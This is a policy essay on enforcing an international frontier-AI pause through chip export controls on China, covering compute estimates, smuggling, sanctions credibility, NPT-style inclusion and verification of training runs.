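Compute is a poor guide to how good a country's models are. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but China's best models are only about six months behind the best American ones. At the coalition's growth rate in the example, a 16-fold gap would equal three years of growth. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap in model quality with their own efficient methods and by training on the outputs of American models.

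The example also ignores algorithmic progress. If better methods made each chip twice as productive every year, the excluded state's 33.8 units would do the work of 135 after two years, more than the coalition had when it paused. A cap on chips alone would not stop either side's AI from improving.

Chips also wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year and the excluded state could not replace any, its 20 units would shrink to about 16 in two years, while a capped coalition that replaced its failed chips would stay at 100. Denial strict enough to also stop domestic production could therefore make the excluded state fall further behind even under a self-binding pause, unless the coalition let its own stock shrink too.

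The growth rate of 1.3 assumes much stricter denial than China has faced so far. The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast that China's AI computing power will grow by about 50 per cent a year between 2025 and 2030, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. At that rate, the excluded state in the example would match the capped coalition in four years instead of six.

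### Buying before each rule

Since 2022, Chinese companies have bought large numbers of American chips before each new rule stopped the sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the main Nvidia purchases in H100 equivalents, which compare the peak computing power of different chips with that of one Nvidia H100.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Number bought | H100 equivalents |
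|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Buyers wanted many of these chips for immediate use, so the figures overstate deliberate stockpiling. Nvidia responded to gradual controls by designing the A800 and H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, then the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule.

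The clearest case of stockpiling involved high-bandwidth memory. The United States announced controls on it on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China that month, according to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). That was enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, more than the report's forecast for all Huawei AI chip shipments in 2025. China obtained 13 million stacks in total. News of the coming rule had circulated for months, so buyers had far more than four weeks to prepare.

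Huawei also acquired more than 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC, in breach of the controls. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without this stock. They favour tighter controls, and their figures are estimates.

Chinese chipmakers have stockpiled equipment too. Japan and the Netherlands often match American equipment controls six months late or not at all, so Chinese companies can order years' worth of equipment from them. Expecting a control can be enough to cause stockpiling. CXMT, China's main maker of computer memory, bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected Washington to put it on the Entity List, which Washington had still not done in September 2025.

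Fear of a cut-off can also lead a country to replace its foreign suppliers. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, although it faced no significant American export controls at the time. The project employed more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. Allen, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, attributes this to fear after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. He thinks no change in American policy would now persuade China to stop replacing foreign chipmaking equipment. A coalition could still surprise Beijing with the timing of a cut-off, but Beijing already knows that one is possible.

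### Smuggled and rented compute

Smuggling has supplied a large but uncertain amount of compute. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and of chips on sale in China. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been discovered. The investment bank Jefferies puts the total at up to 240,000 Nvidia chips since 2024, according to Business Today. That is about half of Epoch AI's median when the median is counted in chips rather than H100 equivalents.

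Abrupt bans seem to increase smuggling. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers reportedly brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China by July. But smuggled chips are hard to gather in one place. China has built several large clusters with them, yet industry insiders quoted in Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* say these clusters fall far short of what developers need for training.

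Renting has grown faster. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that China had access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents, one million of them rented abroad, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Before the November rule, the institute expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented.

The institute's estimates for smuggling are harder to reconcile. It attributes about a fifth of China's current supply to smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. That would be around 900,000 H100 equivalents. It forecasts that the share will be 7 per cent at the end of 2027, which would be only about 600,000. Smuggled chips don't disappear that quickly, so the institute is probably counting different things in the two estimates.

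ChinaTalk's estimate in April was lower, at 2.8 million H100 equivalents in total, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It did not deduct chips that had burned out. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented compute made up about a fifth of China's supply, but a third of the supply suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters. It also estimated that, for every tenth of the rented compute it stopped, the November rule would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping all of it would delay that growth by roughly a year, if the delay kept rising at the same rate.

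### How many chips China can make

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ran from 200,000 AI chips, the US Commerce Department's figure, to several million. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official, explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the total depends on how many chips pass testing and how much factory space Huawei gives to phones. Epoch AI later estimated about 800,000 for 2025, and expects 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia will ship.

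The Institute for Progress compares Huawei with the whole American industry and gets a lower share, about 1 to 2 per cent. Its figures, cited by the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States.

Huawei's 2026 output also shows how a company can get round a shortage. Patel and colleagues had predicted that Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, because China could produce enough high-bandwidth memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 of them. Epoch AI later made a similar estimate of 240,000. But Huawei designed another chip that uses slower, more plentiful memory, and planned to ship 750,000 of them. Epoch AI thinks old stocks and smuggled memory will supply most of the rest.

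Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. Like Japan's oil, each memory stack can be used only once. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. CXMT has begun making the type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean firms started shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of what it produces is usable.

The Council on Foreign Relations projected a falling share like the one in the worked example. It assumed that Huawei would quintuple its production between 2025 and 2027, to four million chips. Even so, the total computing power of the chips Huawei made each year would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. China's share of all installed compute would change more slowly. But Chinese officials who saw only the annual figures could believe they were falling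 behind even as their factories expanded.

### How expectations of superintelligence change the pressure

The urge to act early depends on when leaders expect the compute gap to become decisive. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student, describe eight possible futures in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), first published in Foreign Affairs. The futures differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

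Sullivan and Feldman expect Washington to tighten chip controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it. The United States might then briefly be the only country with superintelligence, and would have to decide whether to prevent others from reaching it. Sullivan and Feldman suggest the two countries could agree to restrain themselves while improving safety, but think the agreement would be fragile because each would distrust the other and could gain by breaking it.

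The conditions that would persuade Washington to impose the strictest denial are also those in which losing chips would do China the most lasting harm. An American debate about using a brief opportunity to block others would give Chinese leaders a reason to act before that opportunity arose.

If AI levels off, both sides have less reason to hurry. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) used this point in reply to Sullivan and Feldman. It argued that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls would mainly cost American companies their sales in China and help Chinese chipmakers replace them.

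Brookings based its case on the claim that AI progress had stalled, and events since February have made that claim outdated. Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and by September Amodei was calling for developers to slow down. But anyone who still expects AI to level off has good reason to prefer looser controls.

The date of an intelligence explosion also determines which side gains by waiting. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects one within a few years, before China can make enough chips of its own. If it comes in the 2030s, the project thinks China will be in a strong position, though strict controls on equipment could delay China's chip independence until late in that decade. A Chinese government that expected superintelligence in 2028 would therefore have the strongest reason to act now, while one that expected it in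 2038 could focus on building fabs. The coalition would have more reason to act early if it expected a late date, because its control over chips would fade in the meantime.

Washington and Beijing may also expect transformative AI at different times. Anthropic expects it by 2028 and wants tighter controls partly for that reason, while Beijing's caps on H200 purchases suggest that it expects a later date. This difference lowers the danger for now, because China would resent strict denial but would not see it as its last chance to act. The difference might disappear if a pause were announced.

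### Ways to pace the denial

The coalition could raise its thresholds over time, letting the excluded state buy better chips as the coalition's own improved. In the example, letting it keep 20 per cent of the coalition's growing level would allow it 125 units after two years. The excluded state would then have little reason to fear decline. American policy on the H200 has some of these features. The chip is older than Nvidia's best, and exports to China may not exceed half the number sold to American customers.

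Such terms can also concede a lot. The Institute for Progress calculated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build supercomputers about as powerful as the best American ones, at roughly 50 per cent higher cost. Rising thresholds suit a government that only wants to keep a lead, but they would defeat a pause, which needs an absolute ceiling. That ceiling might even have to fall as better algorithms allowed dangerous work on fewer chips.

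Advance notice does the most harm when the target can stockpile what it is about to lose. Samsung's memory shipments show how much a buyer can stockpile in a single month, and the same applies to chips and machines. For these goods, the coalition would do better if every member announced and enforced the rule on the same day. But several governments would struggle to keep the plan secret, and a coordinated surprise would alarm Beijing more than another American rule.

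Nobody can store rented computing time, so advance notice weakens restrictions on renting much less than restrictions on chip sales. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that, under guidance issued on 1 December, some data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue. Developers can use those weeks to finish a training run, but losing access would still be a serious setback. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot, a Chinese developer, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute.

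A third option is to limit only new chips. The excluded state would keep the chips it owned and the data centres it already rented. The November rule goes further, since it reaches chips already installed abroad. A limit on new chips would be less of a shock, leave more time to negotiate, and be the easiest limit for the coalition to apply to itself. But existing chips might already be enough for a dangerous project, so the coalition would have to start early.

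The order of the measures matters as well. In a study published before the November rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, suggested that the United States might have deliberately left cloud renting open to see what Chinese companies were doing and to keep a further restriction in reserve. For the same reasons, a coalition enforcing a pause could first stop sales of chips, memory and machines, while keeping monitored renting open for work other than frontier training. It could still end that access quickly if necessary, and until then China would have some advanced compute to lose.

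## Whether a promise to lift the controls would be believed

A coalition that wanted China to accept a pause would have to offer something in return, most obviously sanctions relief. If Chinese leaders expected chip denial to continue whatever they did, they would give up their frontier AI projects and gain nothing by accepting a pause.

### Why a threat needs a matching promise

A threat works only if the target can avoid the punishment by giving in. Pauly (2025), in *When Do Threats Work?*, calls the promise to withhold punishment "coercive assurance". He cites counts in which American threats succeeded only 18 to 31 per cent of the time, and argues that many threats fail because the target expects to be punished even if it gives in.

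The choice can be written as a simple rule. Suppose that denial costs the target D and accepting the pause costs it Y. The target gains by accepting only if

D × (q − s) > Y

where q is the chance that the coalition lifts the denial if the target accepts, and s is the chance that it lifts the denial even if the target refuses. To use invented numbers, let D be 100 and Y be 40. If q is 0.9 and s is 0.1, accepting saves the target an expected 80, so it should accept. If q is 0.5 and s is 0.2, accepting saves only 30, so it should refuse.

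The coalition might then tighten the denial until D reached 150. But if that convinced the target that the coalition wanted to cripple it, and q fell to 0.4, accepting would still save only 30. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma: steps that make a threat stronger also make the promise of relief harder to believe.

He gives three reasons why a target may doubt the promise. The sender may have other demands backed by the same sanctions. South Africa's leaders, for example, thought giving up nuclear weapons would bring no relief while apartheid continued. Another government, or another part of the sender's own, may keep up the punishment. And a concession may reveal something that leads the sender to demand more.

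Pauly's *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a failed assurance. On 28 August, after the oil had been cut off, Japan's ambassador offered significant concessions, and Roosevelt responded by adding two conditions. Assurance worked better in the Cuban missile crisis. Pauly thinks President Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba mattered more to the Soviet withdrawal than his secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey.

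### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007). They divided 174 cases between 1914 and 2000 into 204 episodes and judged sanctions at least partly successful in 70 of them, or 34 per cent. They gave each episode up to four points for how far the sender achieved its goal and up to four for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two. A score of 9 out of 16 counted as a success, even though it could mean that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal the sender only partly achieved.

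| Goal of the sanctions | Success rate, all targets | Success rate, antagonistic targets |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 51% | 13% |
| Regime change or democratization | 31% | 15% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 21% | 0% |
| Weakening a rival's military | 31% | 40% |
| Other major policy change | 30% | 0% |
| All goals | 34% | 19% |

A demand to stop developing frontier AI would probably count as seeking a major policy change, and no sanctions with that goal succeeded against an antagonistic target. Sanctions meant to weaken a rival's military had a higher success rate, 40 per cent, but that category includes the world wars. Across all goals, seven of the nine successes against antagonistic targets involved force or the threat of it. Autocracies gave in less often than democracies.

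Robert Pape, a political scientist, thought even the overall figure was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997), he re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4 per cent. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*, he found that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never made the demanded concessions in eight, and that six were trade disputes.

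The two sides disagree mainly about what sanctions should get credit for. Hufbauer and colleagues include cases where sanctions helped a military campaign, while Pape asks whether sanctions can replace one. *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that studies also disagree about whether the sanctions on Iraq, Libya and Iran succeeded. Pape's stricter test is more relevant to a coalition that hopes to enforce a pause without a war.

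Both counts may miss cases where the threat of sanctions was enough and none were imposed. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, points out that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their pursuit of nuclear weapons in the 1970s when threatened with sanctions. But both countries depended on American protection, and China does not. He also names China, Russia and pre-war Japan among the countries that have resisted Western sanctions.

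Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, explained in 1999 why friends give in to sanctions more readily than rivals. A government that expects more disputes with the country sanctioning it worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, because it would give away something useful and look easy to push around. An ally worries less about this. Governments are therefore most eager to sanction the states that will concede least. A pause would be an especially hard concession for a rival, because what it gave up might have decided the next dispute.

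### What Iraq, Libya and Iran taught later targets

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations promised to lift its ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes and let inspectors in, but it never fully disclosed them. Pauly, using captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, found that Iraq admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew.

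American officials meanwhile suggested that disarmament would not be enough. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he stopped cooperating. The Security Council formally ended the comprehensive sanctions in May 2003, after an American-led invasion had removed him. Later targets of sanctions could conclude that complying is pointless if the country imposing them really wants a different government.

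Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed in December 2003 to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The invasion of Iraq had frightened him, but it also made him suspect that the United States and Britain would disarm him and attack anyway. To reassure him, they shared intelligence from the smuggling network that supplied him, so that he knew he would reveal little by confessing. The United States kept the economic side of the bargain, lifting most of its sanctions in 2004.

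In 2011 American and British aircraft helped rebels overthrow Qaddafi. The two governments intervened because he was violently suppressing an uprising, not because of the weapons deal, but other governments noticed that he no longer had any prospect of a nuclear deterrent. When John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, North Korean state media replied that Washington had coaxed Libya into disarming and then "swallowed it up by force". The danger would be much smaller for China, which would keep its nuclear weapons under an AI pause, but it might still fear giving up a future source of power that it could not quickly recover.

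Iran signed its nuclear deal in 2015, four years after Qaddafi's fall, so a bad precedent does not make agreement impossible. Pauly credits the Obama administration with separating the nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. Congress also passed a law that limited its own power to block relief. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and inspectors repeatedly reported that it was complying.

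President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions despite Iran's verified compliance. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits the following year. Its nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025, while it was again negotiating with the United States. The withdrawal is probably the most relevant precedent for chips, because it showed that a new president can reverse sanctions relief even when the other country has kept its commitments.

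### What a Chinese planner could infer from American chip policy

Washington's recent reversals on chip exports to China began with Nvidia's H20, which the US banned in April 2025. It lifted the ban in July and began issuing licences in August, according to The Daily Star's *US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*.

In December 2025 President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. Under a January 2026 rule, officials would review such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) describes conditions including independent testing of each product in the United States and proof that the exports would not reduce American customers' supply. The government also charged a 25 per cent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

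The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had requested (Mathur (2026), *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but none had received one, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

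Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November, the day after Washington released its new chip rule, the company said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

Beijing and Nvidia also contributed to the shortfall. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia stopped shipping while it still had American permission to sell. But a Chinese planner might care less about who was to blame than about how many usable chips China had received as a result of an American promise.

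The H200 opening lasted less than a year before shipments stopped, so the planner could reasonably expect future relief to be short-lived. Neither that opening nor the return of the H20 was in exchange for a Chinese concession on AI. The H200 decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia, and Kessler defended it as good for American technology.

In the earlier rule, these reversals lower q, because relief may not last, and raise s, because Washington may relent without getting anything in return. Both changes make accepting a pause less attractive to Beijing, which might wait for the next reversal or try to force one by withholding minerals.

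Congress gives the planner another reason to doubt the promise. In December 2025 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would require the government to notify Congress of AI chip sales to adversaries, as it does for arms sales (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025)). His committee approved the bill in January by 42 votes to 2, despite opposition in the White House (Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026)). Senior Democrats had separately demanded the records behind the H200 decision.

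On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Mast published the normally confidential licence figures. Ten days later Michael McCaul, another Republican on the committee, said he expected both parties to support chip legislation in the next Congress (Global Times). A president who offered relief in return for a pause would therefore face opponents in both parties.

### Why the coalition might keep the controls anyway

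Chip controls already serve purposes that a pause would not end. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast said a bill against chip smuggling was "about winning the AI Arms Race". Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that officials hoped even allowing H200 exports to China would slow its drive for self-sufficiency while preserving the American lead.

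Even if China accepted a pause, Washington could keep the same controls for military reasons, or to stay ahead when the pause ended. Pauly describes a similar fear among North Korean officials, who wonder whether the United States would relabel nuclear sanctions as missile or human rights sanctions after a deal. American negotiators excluded security-related controls from the September 2026 trade talks, which gave Beijing some reason to think these controls were never negotiable. A self-binding pause would help by removing part of the commercial motive for the controls, but not the military one.

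### Ways to make relief more believable

The coalition could lift the controls in stages, each after inspectors had verified a step by China, so that neither side would have to risk much at once. For example, it might allow a batch of chips for hospitals and factories after China opened its largest data centres to inspection. Pauly also suggests giving sanctions expiry dates, so that relief happens automatically, and setting up a separate government office to deliver it. Between 2009 and 2019, the US Treasury added twice as many targets to its sanctions lists as it removed, so relief probably needs its own staff.

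Lifting the controls in stages would depend on inspections that barely exist for AI, and honest disclosure could lead to tighter controls. China would have to declare its chips, including smuggled ones. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that Washington would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. An accurate declaration would confirm this. The coalition would need to promise in advance not to punish past smuggling. It could also share its own estimates first, as the United States and Britain did with Libya.

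Legislation could make it harder for a president to reverse relief. Congress could set out which controls would end when China met particular conditions, and forbid the government to reimpose them without a vote for reasons unrelated to those conditions. But the 2015 law on Iran protected relief from Congress but not from the next president, and a later Congress could repeal a law that protected it from both. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and might not last either. The United States left its 1987 missile treaty with Moscow in 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

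Guarantees from allies would help if the allies could keep selling after Washington changed its mind, but at present they probably could not. Samsung and TSMC suspended some shipments to China within days of the November rule. After the United States left the Iran deal, Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel to protect trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before it closed. An allied guarantee would mean little unless Washington first gave up its claim to control the allies' chips. Congress was instead considering a bill to make Japan and the Netherlands follow American equipment controls more closely (The Korea Times).

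The coalition could also deliver some chips before China had done anything, so that China would have part of its reward whatever a later president decided. But the coalition could not take the chips back if China broke the deal, and enough of them could support the training that the pause was meant to stop. Sending small batches or less capable chips would reduce that risk, but it would also make the reward smaller. Beijing might not want the chips, either. In 2025 it raised concerns about possible security risks in Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its products contained "backdoors" for remote control.

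China's best protection against a broken promise might be its power to retaliate. If the United States reimposed chip controls after China had kept its side of the deal, China could cut mineral exports again, so American leaders would have a reason to keep their word even if they disliked the agreement. That protection will weaken as other countries build mineral refineries. A promise to lift the controls would therefore be easier to believe in the next few years than in the 2030s, but a pause might have to last much longer than a few years.

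## Bringing the rival into the agreement instead

China might trust a promise of chip access more if it helped write the rules and could check that the coalition was keeping them. Negotiated inclusion means bringing the excluded state into the pause on agreed terms instead of imposing the pause on it. China would still have to stop developing frontier AI, but the coalition would stop too, and inspectors would check both.

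### What membership would offer and ask

The limit on computing power would probably be the hardest term to settle. Even with an equal limit on the size of each training run, the side with more chips could finish a dangerous run sooner if the agreement collapsed. Arms control specialists use "breakout time" to mean how long a state would need to build a forbidden weapon after abandoning its promises.

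Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that the coalition has 100 units of compute, China has 20, and a dangerous training run would take three months on 100 units.

| Cap | Coalition's compute | China's compute | Coalition's breakout time | China's breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze at present levels | 100 | 20 | 3 months | 15 months |
| Both hold 60 | 60 | 60 | 5 months | 5 months |
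| Both hold 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 months | 15 months |

A proportionate freeze is the easiest option for Washington to accept and the hardest for Beijing, because it preserves the American advantage. Raising China to 60 units would make the two sides equal, but the coalition would have to supply most of the extra chips and would have ten months less warning if China cheated. Lowering the coalition to 20 would give both sides the most warning without strengthening China, but the coalition would have to seal or dismantle four-fifths of its chips, including many that serve ordinary customers. It could keep more chips running if inspectors monitored their use, but it could still expel the inspectors.

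In return for accepting a cap, China could receive chips for hospitals, factories and science, in data centres open to inspection. It would also want a say in changing the limits and ending the pause. If development could resume only when both sides agreed, either could block it forever, but if either could end the pause alone, it would last only as long as the less patient government wanted. An expiry date with the option to renew would be a compromise, but developers might prepare to race as the date approached.

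The terms for leaving the agreement matter for the same reason. A notice period gives the other members time to respond only if inspectors stay and the sealed chips remain sealed until the period ends.

### Designs that link chips to membership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that countries earn the right to import advanced chips by regulating their own AI developers. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would certify each country's rules and monitor whether the country kept them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without certification could not import the best chips. The agreement would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique identity, then add records of who held it, random audits and security features on the chip.

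Belfield's design gives outsiders a clear way to join, but it was not written for a pause. Certified countries could continue frontier training under supervision, and Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies eventually do their frontier training in a joint project. Agreements with adversaries would come last in that project's development. China could therefore meet the conditions for buying chips and still be excluded from the most important project, so the design would do little to calm its fear of decline.

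Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system in *International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (2023). An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies, much as aviation authorities check whether countries oversee their airlines properly. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell chips to those countries. The threat to a country's exports would give it a reason to join even if it made its own chips. But the proposal leaves out military AI, and a pause that exempted armed forces would not cover each side's most worrying projects.

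The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is much harsher towards outsiders. Members would keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out. Members with credible evidence that an outsider was trying to build superintelligence could take "protective actions", up to sabotage and military force. The draft treats China as a founding leader, so these terms are mainly meant for other countries. If China refused to join, applying them to it would amount to the coercive pause that the draft is meant to avoid.

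### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved

The main precedent for offering access in exchange for restraint is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, with help from other members. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, including China, could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

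Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty is only part of the reason, because alliances, cost and American pressure also discouraged governments from building weapons. But its inspections gave governments some assurance that their neighbours weren't building any either.

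The treaty's failures are just as relevant to chips. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. India made the device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Suppliers then agreed to control nuclear exports more tightly, but in 2008 they exempted India from some of the restrictions, which made joining the treaty look less necessary.

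Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War, and later sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Members need to give only three months' notice to leave the treaty.

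Chips would be a stronger incentive than reactors in one way, because fewer companies can supply them. Belfield notes that one to three companies control many of the steps in making AI chips, while each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the use of chips would be harder to monitor. Inspectors can distinguish reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium, whereas the same chips can serve a hospital or help train a forbidden model.

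China joined the NPT in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. A similar treaty that let the United States keep frontier AI but denied it to China would give China the lower status of the non-nuclear states. The NPT is therefore a better model for agreements with the many countries that have no frontier developers. The Cold War missile treaties are a closer match for an agreement between the United States and China, because the United States and the Soviet Union both accepted limits on weapons they already had.

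### The case against inclusion

Opponents can argue that China would join, collect its chips and cheat. The coalition would then have supplied computing power to the rival it feared, much as Canada supplied the reactor that India used to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Delivering chips during the talks might also weaken the coalition's leverage, since China would then have less to lose by walking away.

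The coalition could limit this risk by renting China monitored computing time in other countries, since it could cut off access more easily than it could recover exported chips. Beijing would object that a foreign government could then switch off computers its hospitals rely on. Delivering chips in small batches, each after an inspection, would divide the risk more evenly between the two sides. If the coalition holds out for better terms, it loses leverage as China's own fabs improve.

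Slow talks are a more serious problem. Belfield expects institutions like these to take "years or decades" to build, and frontier AI could be very different by then. A government that was ahead could also stall on purpose. Both sides could freeze their largest training runs while they talked, but such freezes are fragile. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in 1958 while negotiating a ban, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 with no agreement in place. The three countries agreed on a partial ban in 1963.

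Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and they recommend that the United States pursue safety both alone and with others. If they are right, there is more time to negotiate than American talk of a race implies, and slow progress would do less harm. But a sudden chip cut-off could start the race that the negotiations were meant to prevent.

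### What inspectors could detect

Whether cheating is a decisive objection depends on how much computing a state would need to hide. The table assumes the state uses Nvidia H100 chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The middle row is Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

| Size of training run, in operations | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (draft treaty's ceiling) | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
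| 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | 100 years | 19 months | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ | 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |

A site with 100,000 of these chips would use well over 100 megawatts, and satellites and electricity records could probably reveal it. A thousand chips would need a little over one megawatt and could fit inside an ordinary factory. Existing methods could expose a large new frontier project, but they might miss a breach of the draft treaty's ceiling. This gap in detection would widen as better algorithms made small sites more capable, or if developers learned to train one model across many sites.

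Sales records would help inspectors find chips that satellites missed, but only if the records were complete. Outside estimates of how many chips smugglers have brought into China differ widely. Even if China declared every smuggled chip, the coalition could not be sure that it had. China would have similar doubts about chips that American companies held overseas.

Inspectors could learn more at declared sites. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answered too slowly might be busy with an unreported training run, and inspectors would not see the owner's data. The test would not find undeclared chips, and no international inspectorate uses it yet. In 2025, Barnett and Scher still listed how to monitor known compute as an open research question. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could eventually help monitor arms control,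 but a pause would probably have to begin before governments trusted AI with that task.

Verification is useful if it catches a dangerous breach early enough for the other side to respond, even if it misses small ones. Current methods might do this for projects with tens of thousands of chips. An agreement signed now would therefore have to rely on large safety margins and whistleblowers, and would be too weak to justify shipping China huge numbers of chips at once.

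### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but nothing they have announced comes close to a pause. They held an AI dialogue in September, during their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, which was the first under the trade mechanism. Officials from the two countries had previously met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI safety.

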